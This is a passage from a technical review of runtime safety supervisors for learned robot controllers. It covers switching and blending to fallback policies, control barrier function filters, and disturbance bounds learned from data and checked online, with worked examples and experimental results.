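The same robots had to cross a circle 20 units wide while staying at least 1.7 units apart. In a run with 12 robots, the supervisor rejected the proposed commands ten times, and all 12 still reached their targets with a minimum separation of 1.724 units. This run was unusually successful. When Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues repeated the experiment in a later paper, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, only 8 per cent of the robots reached their targets or came close.

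In the failed runs, the stored sequences sent all the robots out of the circle to avoid collisions. An ordinary predictive planner, standing in for the learned controller, then resumed control for a few steps until another conflict arose and the stored sequences sent the robots outwards again. After 200 steps, the 12 robots were on average almost 23 units from their targets, further than when they started. Sheikhi and colleagues compare this to a livelock, in which a program stays busy but makes no progress. Hysteresis would not necessarily help, because the conflict is still there whenever the robots turn back.

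This happened because the supervisor overrode all the robots even if only two were about to collide. The improved version, called command blending, starts with the proposed commands for all the robots. If the check fails, it switches one robot at a time to its stored sequence, checking again after each switch, until the check passes. In the worst case, all the robots end up on their stored sequences, which are known to be safe together, so the original proof still applies.

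| Robots | Reached their targets, all switch together | Reached their targets, command blending |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 42% | 100% |
| 12 | 8% | 99% |
| 13 | 0% | 94% |
| 14 | 0% | 88% |
| 15 | 0% | 80% |
| 16 | 0% | 59% |

The paper reports 20 runs for each setting, but the first two percentages in the middle column and their standard deviations match 12 runs with five and one complete successes, respectively. The exact rates without blending are uncertain, but the difference is far too large for this to change the conclusion. Blending requires extra computation because the supervisor may have to repeat its check once for every robot.

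### Searching for the latest safe switch

Model predictive shielding (MPS) also simulates ahead at run time, but it uses a known fallback policy instead of a planner. The supervisor simulates the learned controller for one control interval $\Delta t$ and then the fallback for a fixed time. If the simulated machine stays out of the failure set and ends in the terminal set, the learned controller may act for that interval. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

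This can reject harmless actions. Suppose a robot is about to pass above a round obstacle, and its fallback is to drive to a line below it. If it switched now, the fallback would take it straight through the obstacle. If it switched after passing, the way down would be clear. Kim and colleagues use nearly this layout to show the difference between MPS and a later method called gatekeeper, which tries many switching times up to a horizon $T_H$ and picks the latest one that works:

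$$T_S^\star(x) = \max\{\,T_S \in [0, T_H] : \text{learned controller for } T_S\text{, then fallback, is safe}\,\}.$$

The learned controller stays in control if $T_S^\star$ is greater than zero. It can continue until the approved time runs out, unless a new search extends that time.

Kim's group proves that gatekeeper accepts the learned controller in every state where MPS does. MPS accepts it if switching to the fallback after $\Delta t$ is safe, and gatekeeper also checks that switching time, provided $T_H$ is at least $\Delta t$. A similar result covers nearly all the states in which Backup CBF, the third method in their review, makes no change. These results compare decisions made in the same state, but over a whole run the methods take the machine to different states, so gatekeeper is not guaranteed to intervene less often overall.

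In simulation, it did. A robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback was to hide in a pocket at the side or, once the robot had reached the goal, to stay there. Under MPS, the robot returned to the pocket every time the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. Under gatekeeper, it waited for the obstacle to pass once and then drove to the goal. In the second task, a simulated car with eight state variables followed a clear motorway lane, and the fallback was to change to an empty lane further across. The percentages are averages over five runs with random starting conditions:

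| | MPS | gatekeeper | Backup CBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway: time under the learned controller's role | 55.3% | 87.5% | 28.8% |
| Hallway: reached the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Motorway: time under the learned controller's role | 67.5% | 100% | 60.8% |
| Motorway: reached the goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The controllers in these tests were conventional, but the supervisors would treat a learned controller the same way. In the hallway, gatekeeper took 10.9 milliseconds per check, compared with 1.3 for MPS. Gatekeeper can test each candidate switching time independently, and running those tests in parallel reduced its time to 1.3 milliseconds as well. With a short horizon or only a few candidate times, gatekeeper behaves almost like MPS.

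Gatekeeper accepts a larger range of states than MPS, but it depends on predictions over a longer time. These simulations do not test the effect of that dependence because their model has no disturbance. Between the pocket and the goal, the robot crosses a part of the hallway from which it cannot return to the pocket in time, so it is safe there only if the task controller behaves as predicted. MPS relies on such a prediction for a single interval, a tenth of a second in this test, whereas gatekeeper's approved switching times averaged six seconds. A robust version would have to account for every possible effect of a disturbance over those six seconds, which would rule out some of the later switching times.

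### Switching between linear controllers

In *Ensuring the Safety of Uncertified Linear State-Feedback Controllers via Switching*, Lu and Mo (2022) calculate how much switching degrades performance in a linear system $x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k$, where $w_k is random noise and the operator does not know $A$ and $B$. The learned controller applies $u = K_1x$, which may make the system unstable. The fallback $u = K_0x$ is known to keep it stable. If the length of the state vector, $\|x\|$, reaches a threshold $M$, the fallback takes over for at least $t$ steps, where $t$ is called the dwell time.

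They use a two-variable system to show why the dwell time matters. The system is stable when left alone, so the fallback is to do nothing. In the trial they present, the controller learned a bad gain from noisy data, and without a supervisor the state grew exponentially. With $M = 10$ and a dwell time of one step, the state kept oscillating around the threshold. With a dwell time of 30 steps, a single switch to the fallback was enough, because the state was small and the gain had improved by the time the learned controller returned.

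A fallback can also enlarge the state before shrinking it. In this system, a state of $(0, 10)$ grows to a length of about 21 under the fallback, even without noise, and takes 13 steps to get back below 10. Switching too quickly between two controllers can destabilise a system even if each controller is stable on its own. Lu and Mo's analysis of performance therefore requires a dwell time long enough for the fallback to shrink the state, using the same measure of size by which a stable learned controller shrinks it.

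The papers measure performance by $J$, the average per-step cost $x^\top Qx + u^\top Ru$ over an infinite run, where $Q$ and $R$ weight the state and action. With an unstable controller and no supervisor, $J$ is infinite. The switching rule makes it finite, but in the first paper the upper bound still depends on the learned gain, so a worse controller has a weaker guarantee.

In a second paper, *Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022), they removed this dependence by changing the trigger. The fallback now takes over when the two controllers disagree too much, that is, when $\|(K_1 - K_0)x\| \ge M$. While the learned controller is in control, its command differs from the fallback's by less than $M$. The system therefore behaves like the stable fallback system with an additional disturbance smaller than $M$, however bad the learned gain is. This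 leads to the bound

$$J \le \kappa\,\mathrm{tr}(WP_0) + \big(2\|R\| + \kappa\,\|P_0\|\,\|B\|^2\big)\,M^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{8(1+\rho_0)}{(1-\rho_0)^2}.$$

Here $W$ is the covariance of the noise, $P_0$ is a matrix that measures the future cost of a state under the fallback, and $\rho_0$, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the fallback reduces that cost. None of these depends on the learned controller.

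The bound is very loose. For the one-variable system $x_{k+1} = 0.8x_k + u_k + w_k$, with no action as the fallback and $M$, the weights and the noise variance all equal to 1, the bound is about 564, while the cost of the fallback alone is 2.8. The theorem proves that the cost stays finite but does not give a useful estimate of it. A finite average cost is also a weaker kind of safety than the robust requirement, because it does not keep the machine out of a failure set. With Gaussian noise, the state will eventually exceed any limit.

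A higher threshold weakens the protection, since the bound grows with $M^2$, but it also reduces unnecessary switching when the learned controller is good. For Gaussian noise, the performance lost by supervising a stable learned controller is at most of order $t^{1/4}e^{-cM^2}$, where $c$ depends on the system, and this bound shrinks very quickly as $M$ grows. For noise with more frequent extreme values, the corresponding bound is $t^{1/4}/M$, which shrinks more slowly, so the same performance requires a much higher threshold.

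Lu and Mo tested the rule on a simplified simulation of the Tennessee Eastman Process, a standard model of a chemical plant, with eight state variables and four inputs. The plant is stable on its own, so the fallback was again to do nothing. With a slightly unstable gain, the state grew exponentially without the supervisor but stayed bounded with it. They then used the best possible gain and raised the threshold from 0.4 to 3.1, with 100,000 simulated runs at each value. The extra cost fell faster and faster, which matches the theory.

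The earlier paper used the same plant with a gain that was still being learned. The threshold and dwell time grew with the logarithm of the number of steps, which gave the controller more freedom over time. The supervisor kept the cost finite while the early gains were unstable, and later added a small cost that shrank towards zero as the gain improved. This schedule is suitable only if the gain eventually approaches the optimal one. If learning failed, the threshold would keep rising, and so would the guaranteed limit on the cost.

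## Correcting the proposed action

Switching to the fallback policy can replace a nearly acceptable action with a drastic one. A supervisor can instead apply the permitted action closest to the proposed one. Wabersich and Zeilinger's supervisor finds this action by planning a trajectory at every step. A control barrier function removes the need for this plan by turning the safety requirement into an inequality that the current action must satisfy.

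### A speed limit near the boundary

A control barrier function $h(x)$ is non-negative inside a safe set and negative outside it. The supervisor limits how fast $h$ may fall, and the limit tightens as the machine approaches the boundary. If the state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = p(x) + q(x)u$, the action $u$ has to satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(p(x) + q(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The left-hand side is the rate of change of $h$. The function $\alpha$ is zero at zero and increases with $h$. The simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is the decrease rate. Then $h$ never falls below $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, so it can approach zero but not reach it. For $h$ to be valid, every state in the safe set must have an action that the actuators can deliver and that satisfies the inequality.

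When the learned controller proposes $u_L$, the supervisor solves

$$\min_{u \in \mathcal{U}} \|u - u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(p(x) + q(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, so this is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. If $u_L$ already satisfies the constraint, the supervisor applies it unchanged.

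A disturbance $d$ adds to the rate of change of the state, and the robust version of the constraint allows for the worst one within the bound:

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(p(x) + q(x)u\big) + \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \nabla h(x)\cdot d \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If the bound limits the length of $d$ to $\delta$, the extra term equals $-\delta\|\nabla h(x)\|$. It does not depend on $u$, so the problem remains a quadratic program.

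### The inequality at work

Take a system with $\dot{x} = u + d$ that must keep $x \ge 0$, with a disturbance of at most 0.2 in either direction. With $h = x$ and a decrease rate of 1, the robust constraint is

$$u \ge -x + 0.2.$$

At $x = 1$, the learned controller proposes −2 and the supervisor applies −0.8. If the controller keeps proposing −2 and the disturbance is always −0.2, $x$ shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If there is no disturbance, a system that starts at 0.2 or above stays at least 0.2 from the boundary, although it could safely go closer.

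This gap is $0.2/\gamma$, so a higher decrease rate $\gamma$ narrows it. However, a digital supervisor holds each action until its next check, which limits how high the rate can be. Hsu and colleagues require a rate below $1/\Delta t$, where $\Delta t$ is the time between checks, so a supervisor that checks ten times a second needs a rate below 10. With a rate of 20, the constraint would permit an action of −19.8 at $x = 1$, and the worst disturbance would put the system at −1 by the next check.

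A low rate makes the supervisor intervene earlier than necessary. At $x = 1$, a switching supervisor with ten checks a second would allow the proposed −2, because the system cannot get below 0.78 before the next check. The barrier supervisor with a rate of 1 cuts the action by more than half. But its correction grows gradually as the system approaches the boundary, which avoids the chattering of a switching supervisor.

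### Why actuator limits make the function hard to find

The example had no limit on $u$. If the actuator could deliver only 0.1 in either direction, no action would satisfy the constraint at $x = 0$, and $h = x$ would not be a valid barrier function.

The quadrotor's altitude $z$, the obvious choice for $h$, also does not work, because thrust changes the falling speed $v$ first and the altitude only afterwards. With $h = z$, the rate of change of $h$ is $-v$, which does not contain the thrust, so the supervisor cannot use the inequality to correct the proposed thrust.

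The usual remedy is a high-order control barrier function, which applies the same idea twice. It requires the falling speed to stay below $\gamma z$, and then limits how fast the difference $\gamma z - v$ may shrink. Thrust does affect this difference directly. But suppose, as before, that full thrust brakes at 6 m/s² and the disturbance can reach 1.5 m/s². With $\gamma = 2$, the inequality gives wrong answers in both directions:

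- At 2 metres and 4 m/s, the craft is on the boundary, and the inequality demands 9.5 m/s² of braking. The program has no solution, although full thrust could stop the craft within 1.78 metres.
- At 2.5 metres and 5 m/s, the craft is also on the boundary and therefore counts as safe. In the worst case it needs 2.78 metres to stop, so no policy can guarantee its safety.

If we consider only the floor, full thrust satisfies the inequality everywhere in the 2.8-metre room when $\gamma = 1.2$. But at a height of 1.5 metres, the craft may then descend at no more than 1.8 m/s, about half the 3.7 m/s that is safe there.

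The best function for this craft is the value function from reachability analysis, $V = z - v^2/9$, which is the altitude minus the worst-case stopping height. Hsu and colleagues note that the value function is a valid barrier function whenever it is continuously differentiable. At 1.5 metres and 3 m/s, $V$ is 0.5. With a decrease rate of 5, the supervisor would replace a proposed free fall with braking at 2.25 m/s², whereas a switching supervisor would brake at 6 m/s². Full thrust satisfies the inequality wherever $V \ge 0$.

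Computing the value function on a grid becomes impractical for larger machines. Designers have also derived barrier functions by hand, by algebraic optimisation and from data. According to Hsu's review, these methods tend to scale poorly and work only for restricted classes of systems.

### Building the function from a fallback policy

The supervisor can use a fallback policy to compute a barrier function without a grid. It simulates the fallback from the current state and records two margins: the smallest safety margin along the path, and the margin by which the path ends inside the terminal set. The smaller of the two is the value of the barrier function, and if it is non-negative, the fallback works from this state. For the descending quadrotor under full thrust and the worst disturbance, the smallest safety margin is the lowest altitude on the way down, which is again $V$.

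Backup CBF, which Kim and colleagues review, uses this function in a quadratic program. The program requires calculating how the current action would shift the simulated path, and it has one inequality for the end of the path and one for each of a finite number of points along it. The fallback policy is used only to form these inequalities, and the machine executes the program's solution. Kim and colleagues' version assumes a model without disturbances.

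*Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So et al., 2025) adds disturbances and removes the need for a known terminal set. Its Robust Policy CBF is the smallest margin that ever occurs under a chosen policy, for the worst disturbance. This is a valid barrier function for any policy that respects the actuator limits. While the policy is in control, the smallest margin still to come cannot fall, because the earlier calculation already included every future moment. The policy's own action therefore always satisfies the inequality. A poor policy still gives a valid function, but one with a small safe set.

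The computation needs three approximations. One is that the simulation stops after a finite time, so the result is valid only if the smallest margin always occurs before then. In a Segway simulation without disturbances, simulating for 5 seconds classified too many states as safe, and the supervisor failed when started from one of them. Simulating for 10 seconds gave practically the same safe region as simulating for 30.

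Simulating in time steps causes a less obvious error. A robot moving at 1.2 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² stops after 0.72 metres, and a simulation with half-second steps gives a furthest point of 0.70 metres. But the quadratic program also uses how much that distance changes with speed. The true rate is 1.2 metres for each additional m/s, while the simulation gives 1.0. Knoedler and colleagues fit a smooth curve through the simulated margins and use the curve's extreme value, which removes the error in this example.

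The supervisor samples a fixed number of disturbance sequences, many of them at the extremes of the bound, and uses the worst, because finding the true worst case would require checking every possible sequence. This protects against the sampled disturbances within the simulated time, but does not guarantee safety against every disturbance within the bound.

### The quadcopter comparison

Knoedler's group tested the method on a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter. They modeled it as a point that accelerates exactly as commanded and treated the model's difference from the real aircraft as a disturbance in acceleration. They generated random target paths and put a circular obstacle where a path was densest. The supervisor simulated 64 disturbance sequences over 5 seconds and ran 100 times a second on a laptop.

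With a decrease rate of 5, the robust supervisor kept the aircraft clear of the obstacle on all six paths. With the non-robust version, which leaves disturbances out of its simulations, the aircraft hit the obstacle on all six. The robust version was safe at every rate the experimenters tried, but the non-robust version avoided the obstacle only when the rate was small enough.

The test covered only six paths around one obstacle, but the contrast is clear because the two supervisors differed only in how they treated disturbances. A low decrease rate is also not a general substitute for the robust term. In the one-variable example, a supervisor without that term enforces $u \ge -\gamma x$. If the controller keeps pushing towards the boundary, a steady disturbance of −0.2 carries the system to $x = -0.2/\gamma$, so a lower rate leads to a deeper violation.

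### When several limits compete for one motor

A machine often has several constraints, each with its own barrier function. Even if each constraint can be satisfied on its own, there may be no action that satisfies all of them at once. Fikri works out exactly when robust constraints and actuator limits are compatible for a linear system with a single actuator.

His example is a simulated two-wheeled balancing robot that has to stay within 8 centimetres of its starting point and lean no more than 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). The same wheel torque affects both position and lean, so a torque that stops the body from falling forwards also drives the wheels forwards, towards the position limit.

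Each robust constraint has the form $a_j u \ge b_j$, where $b_j$ includes the worst-case disturbance and model error. If $a_j$ is positive, the constraint sets a lower bound of $b_j/a_j$ on the torque. If it is negative, the same ratio is an upper bound. The motor adds one bound of each kind. All the requirements are compatible exactly when

$$u_{\text{low}} \le u_{\text{high}},$$

where $u_{\text{low}}$ is the largest lower bound and $u_{\text{high}}$ the smallest upper bound. The corrected action is then the proposed one, raised to $u_{\text{low}}$ if it is too small or lowered to $u_{\text{high}}$ if it is too large. This formula took 11 microseconds per update, compared with 267 for a numerical solver. With several actuators, the bounds no longer reduce to two numbers, but a computer can still check whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

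When the range of allowed torque was narrowest in the hardest test, the lean limit required at least 1.173 newton-metres, and the motor could deliver up to 1.18. The controller proposed 0.767, and the supervisor raised it to 1.173. With the linear model, the supervisor kept the robot within its limits for all 16 combinations of extreme model errors, whereas the robot broke a limit in all 16 without the supervisor.

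A robust supervisor with a fixed disturbance bound of 12 newtons had no permitted action even at the start, when the robot was standing still. The torque had to be at least 0.76 newton-metres to allow for a push in one direction and at most −0.76 to allow for a push in the other. Fikri's supervisor avoids this conflict by estimating the current disturbance and allowing only for the estimation error. But the conflict also depends on the decrease rates, which Fikri set to 8 for every constraint. With the published figures, rates of 16 would make the requirements compatible at the start, though not necessarily later.

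The condition tests only the present moment and does not ensure recursive feasibility, so the supervisor can apply a permitted action and reach a state where none exists. Fikri also gives a condition for checking a whole region of states in advance, but it does not show that the robot stays in that region. When he replaced the linear model with nonlinear equations of motion, 8 of the 16 cases in the hardest test ended after about two seconds with no permitted action. The linear test had left a margin of only 0.007 newton-metres, and the supervisor's error bound did not cover the nonlinear terms.

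### Corrections that bring the machine to a halt

A supervisor that keeps a machine safe can also prevent it from ever reaching its goal. Suppose a robot on a plane moves at exactly the commanded velocity. Its goal is (0, 0), and a circular obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). When the robot is at (4, 0), on the edge of the obstacle farthest from the goal, the controller proposes a velocity of (−4, 0), straight into the obstacle. The permitted velocity closest to this is zero, so the robot stops and stays there.

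How much the resting point at (4, 0) matters depends on how the robot moves near it. If the controller commands a velocity of $(-x_1, -x_2)$, the resting point is unstable, so a robot slightly to one side of it slides around the obstacle and reaches the goal. If the controller commands $(-x_1, -5x_2)$, the robot also reaches the goal when there is no obstacle. With the obstacle, however, a displaced robot returns to (4, 0), and robots from a whole region of starting points end up trapped there.

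Changing the supervisor can also remove the trap. If the quadratic program gives sideways changes half the weight of forward ones, the correction contains more sideways motion, enough in this example to make the resting point unstable again.

The method in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres et al., 2026) automates this adjustment by tuning the controller's gains, the decrease rate and the weights in the quadratic program together. In each round, it simulates the supervised system from 512 random starting points and changes the settings to bring the robot closer to its goal. The update rule also ensures that the controller alone would always stabilise the system at the goal, even if training stops early.

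They tested it in simulation on robots that move at the commanded velocity:

| Surroundings | Unwanted resting points before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a disc | Two, one of them stable | None seen |
| One round obstacle | One, stable | One, unstable |
| Five elliptical obstacles and outer walls | Four, three of them stable | Only unstable ones |

After optimisation, the robot reached its goal from every starting point shown. With a single obstacle, the best possible result for a linear controller of this kind is one unstable resting point, because the hole in the safe set makes at least one unavoidable.

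Optimisation does not weaken the safety constraint, which holds for any positive decrease rate and any valid weights. No traps appeared in the simulated runs, but the method's theorem does not rule them out. The runs used linear controllers and had no disturbances or actuator limits. Joint optimisation also reduces the separation between controller and supervisor. Engineers can still replace the controller without losing safety, but the new one may have traps.

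### Choosing between correction and switching

Correction works best when a valid barrier function is available and small changes to an action have small effects. For example, a drone that approaches a wall slightly too fast can slow down a little and continue its task. The supervisor only has to solve one small optimisation problem per step, or evaluate a formula if there is a single constraint.

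Correcting the proposed action works less well when safety depends on a complete manoeuvre, such as pulling into a side pocket or changing lanes. Backup CBF failed to reach the goal in the hallway. It also left a low share of actions unchanged in Kim's tests, though this measure overstates the weakness because it counts a slight adjustment the same as a full override. On the motorway, Backup CBF needed 27.9 milliseconds per step, more than half of the 50 available, compared with 2.6 for the simplest switching method.

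The quadratic program also requires the action to enter the equations of motion linearly. Knoedler and colleagues had to leave the throttle to a separate controller in a simulation of an F-16 because the throttle enters the equations nonlinearly. An action between two distinct options, such as turning left or right around an obstacle, may be the worst choice.

Switching is also preferable when the learned controller has failed altogether. If the failed controller keeps pushing outwards, a supervisor that only corrects its actions lets it hold the machine near the boundary indefinitely. If the disturbance in the one-variable example were −0.3 instead of the assumed −0.2, the system would come to rest 0.1 beyond the boundary. A supervisor that switches early and then waits before returning control can use the fallback to move the machine well inside the safe set.

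## Estimating the disturbance bound and detecting its failure

A designer has to choose a disturbance bound, usually before knowing much about the real disturbances. A wide bound shrinks the robust safe set, so the supervisor overrides many harmless actions. A narrow bound may be false, and then the guarantee no longer applies. For a quadrotor that can brake at 6 m/s² and is descending at 3 m/s, widening the bound from 1.5 to 3 m/s² raises the stopping height from 1.0 to 1.5 metres. If the supervisor uses the narrower bound and starts braking at 1.0 metres, but the air pushes down at 3 m/s², the craft hits the floor at about 1.7 m/s.

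The supervisor can ease this dilemma by learning the bound from measurements. It can fit a statistical model to the measured disturbances and use a confidence interval as the bound. Alternatively, it can start with a set of possible parameters for the machine and discard those that the measurements contradict. Either method can produce a false bound, so the supervisor also needs a way to check the bound during operation.

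### A bound from measured disturbances

The supervisor can measure a disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the machine's actual acceleration. If the model predicts an upward acceleration of 2 m/s² and the quadrotor achieves 1.6 m/s², the disturbance in that state was −0.4 m/s². Fisac and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to these differences. This statistical model gives a best estimate $\bar d(x)$ of the disturbance at every state $x$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. It depends on a kernel, a function that specifies how similar the disturbances at two states are likely to be. With the usual kernel, similarity decreases with the distance between the states, so $\sigma(x)$ is small near the measurements and large far from them.

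The disturbance bound at each state is then an interval around the best estimate:

$$\hat{\mathcal{D}}(x) = \big[\,\bar d(x) - z\,\sigma(x),\;\; \bar d(x) + z\,\sigma(x)\,\big].$$

Fisac's group used 95 per cent intervals, for which $z$ is 1.96. As an example, suppose that the disturbance has a standard deviation of 1 m/s² before any measurements and that similarity fades over about half a metre. Ignoring speed and measurement error, a single measurement of −0.4 at a height of 1 metre gives these bounds:

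| Height (m) | Best estimate (m/s²) | Standard deviation (m/s²) | Bound (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | −0.39 | 0.20 | −0.78 to 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.98 | −2.00 to 1.84 |

The supervisor calculates the bound at each point on a grid of states, then recomputes the value function $V$ and the robust safe set. The set grows where the craft has flown in calm air.

The bound depends heavily on the kernel's settings. If similarity faded over two metres instead of half a metre, the bound at 0.1 metres would narrow to between −1.20 and 0.48, even with no measurements near the floor. Fisac's software chooses the settings that best explain the data and refits them for every new bound, so a short flight can produce an overconfident model.

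### What the 95 per cent covers

If the model is right, the interval contains the disturbance at any single state with 95 per cent probability. A safety guarantee requires the bound to hold at many states at once. If the errors at 25 states were independent, all 25 intervals would be correct only 28 per cent of the time. Neighbouring states have similar errors, so the real probability is higher, but still below 95 per cent.

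In *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues calculate how wide a bound must be to hold at every state at once. They tested it on a simulated system with two state variables, using 100 noise-free measurements. The table gives the widths in standard deviations, with the standard Gaussian values for a single state added for comparison. "Recovered" is the share of the true safe set that the computed set covers.

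| Confidence | Width for one state | Width for the whole grid | Recovered | Width for the continuous region | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 4.7 | 74.6% | 6.5 | 63.0% |
| 99% | 3.0 | 5.3 | 70.9% | 7.3 | 54.5% |
| 99.9% | 3.7 | 5.6 | 68.3% | 8.0 | 48.7% |

At 90 per cent confidence, a bound that holds across the whole grid is about twice as wide as one for a single state. The grid bounds held almost exactly as often as their stated confidence level required. The bounds for the continuous region were wider than necessary, since they held practically every time even when designed for 90 per cent confidence.

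This test favoured the method, because Oh's group had drawn the system's dynamics at random from the same Gaussian process that the method assumes. For a real machine, nobody knows whether such a model is right. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use a bound that replaces this assumption with a limit $B$ on the complexity of the unknown function, which mathematicians measure with a quantity called the RKHS norm. The interval then extends $\beta_n$ standard deviations to either side, where

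$$\beta_n = B + 4\lambda\sqrt{\gamma_n + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the measurement noise, $\gamma_n$ describes how much one can learn about the function from $n$ measurements, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of error. Koller and colleagues note that no such guarantee is possible for arbitrary functions, so an assumption such as the limit $B$ is necessary.

The difficulty is finding $B$. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently cannot derive it from what they normally know about a machine. They studied algorithms that tune a controller by trying only settings that a Gaussian process predicts to be safe. To their knowledge, all earlier implementations of the most popular family of these algorithms replaced $\beta_n$ with a rule of thumb, usually 2, and so lost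 the theoretical guarantee. The full study, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), tested such a rule on 100 randomly generated functions and found that it produced false bounds and unsafe trials. A usable limit on the norm is still rarely available in practice, according to *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

Fisac's 1.96 is close to this rule of thumb. It is correct for a single state if the disturbance follows the assumed Gaussian process, but this assumption is hard to verify. The survey *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) recommends bounds that do not depend on such a prior when an application requires robust guarantees.

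Fiedler and colleagues propose the simpler assumption that limits on the function's rate of change and on the measurement error are known. Suppose the disturbance changes by at most 2 m/s² per metre of height and measurements are off by at most 0.1 m/s². If the measured disturbance at 1 metre is −0.4 m/s², the true disturbance is between −0.7 and −0.1 m/s² at 1.1 metres, and between −2.3 and 1.5 m/s² at 0.1 metres. Engineers can judge these limits more easily than a norm, for example from physics or detailed simulations. Oh's group counters that a limit on the rate of change is hard to certify from finite data, and that using a single limit for all states makes the bound too wide where the function changes slowly. Their method recovered more of the true safe set than an earlier method based on such a limit, even when they calculated the earlier method's limit from the true dynamics.

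More data can reduce uncertainty about the model, but they do not stop the wind. Fisac's model treats the disturbance as a fixed function of the state and any remaining variation as measurement noise. With enough data, the interval could therefore become very narrow even though gusts continued. Farokhi, Leong and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems*, keep a separate margin for random noise. As data accumulate, their margin for model error shrinks to zero, provided the machine moves in sufficiently varied ways. The noise margin remains and, in the basic version of the method, is

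$$\sqrt{2rn/\delta},$$

where $r$ is a limit on the noise variance, $n$ the number of state variables and $\delta$ the permitted probability of failure per step. With two variables, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a $\delta$ of 5 per cent, this margin is 0.89, or about nine standard deviations. Farokhi's group reduces it by also estimating the noise from data.

### Checking the bound between updates

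Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, and conditions can change in the meantime. Between updates, the supervisor of Fisac and colleagues continues to use the old safe set but adds each new measurement to the Gaussian process. It then calculates the local confidence $\lambda(x)$, the probability that the disturbance at the current state lies within the bound still in use. The learned controller may act only if

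$$V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \lambda(x) > \lambda_0,$$

where $\lambda_0$ is a threshold chosen by the designer. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over until confidence recovers.

Suppose the supervisor computed its bound from an estimate of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², giving ±0.98 m/s². If new measurements move the estimate to −0.5 and leave the standard deviation unchanged, $\lambda$ drops from 95 to 83 per cent. At an estimate of −1.0 it is 48 per cent. With a threshold of 70 per cent, the larger shift would trigger the fallback but the smaller one would not. A threshold close to 95 per cent would trigger the fallback after minor deviations, while a very low one would keep the learned controller running even after the bound had probably failed.

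With probability at least $\lambda$, $V$ does not fall at the current state if the fallback policy takes over. This guarantee is local because the disturbance bound may be wrong at the next state. A global guarantee requires the bound to be correct only at one level of $V$, such as $V = 0.5$, because the machine must cross that level to reach the failure set and the fallback policy can stop it there.

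The supervisor therefore needs only one reliable level between the current value of $V$ and zero. The probability that such a level exists is the global confidence:

$$\gamma(x) = P\big(\text{for some } \alpha \in [0, V(x)],\; d(y) \in \hat{\mathcal{D}}(y) \text{ at every state } y \text{ with } V(y) = \alpha\big).$$

If the fallback policy takes over when $\gamma$ drops to a threshold $\gamma_0$, the machine stays safe forever with probability at least $\gamma_0$, assuming the Gaussian process is right. The supervisor has to act early enough, because fewer levels remain to rely on as $V$ falls.

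Calculating $\gamma$ is difficult because each level contains infinitely many states, and the numerical methods that Fisac's group cites can efficiently handle only about 25 at a time. The group suggests checking each level separately at about 25 sample states and using the most reliable level, which gives an approximate lower limit on $\gamma$. This can still be too slow for a mobile robot's on-board computer, so the group used only the local check in its flights.

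### The three flights

Fisac's group tested different parts of the system in three experiments:

| | Untrained controller | Learned bound | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Pelican | Pelican | Hummingbird (lighter) |
| Controller's initial weights | Zero | Tuned by hand | Tuned by hand |
| Initial bound | ±1.5 m/s² | ±1.5 m/s² | ±2 m/s² |
| Bound recomputed in flight | No | Yes | No |
| Local confidence check | Off | On | Compared on and off |

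In the first experiment, the quadrotor learned to fly without hitting the floor. The disturbance bound was fixed, so the experiment tested only the basic switching rule. The supervisor's interventions also slowed learning, because the algorithm learns from the results of its own commands and gained little information while the fallback policy was in control.

In the second experiment, the aircraft followed the same path. After 10 seconds, the supervisor fitted a Gaussian process to the data, and about two seconds later it began using a new safe set, which was too large. The measured disturbances soon came close to the edge of the new bound, local confidence fell, and the fallback policy repeatedly made the aircraft climb. For several seconds, the aircraft did not follow its path down to the floor.

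The supervisor then computed another bound from the first 20 seconds of flight, which gave a safe set larger than the original but smaller than the faulty one. The aircraft resumed its task, and confidence never again fell far enough to trigger the fallback. The aircraft had never left the final safe set, even before the supervisor computed it. A nominal 95 per cent interval had therefore been too narrow at first, and the online check had compensated for the error.

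The third experiment used the fan mentioned earlier, which stood on the floor and pointed slightly upwards, so its effect was strongest near the ground. The experimenters switched it on after about 45 seconds, while the aircraft was following a slow wave-like path. Without the confidence check, the aircraft repeatedly hit the ground. With the check, the supervisor quickly detected the mismatch near the floor, and the fallback policy kept the aircraft out of the affected region for the rest of the flight. The same thing happened when the path led down again.

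The fan comparison is the best evidence for online checking, because the outcomes differed greatly and the check was the only component that changed. But it covers only two flights and one kind of disturbance.

### A fallback computed from a false bound

The supervisor computes its fallback policy from the disturbance bound, so when it detects that the bound is false, it hands control to a policy that relies on the same false bound. It is then unclear why the fallback should be any more trustworthy than the learned controller.

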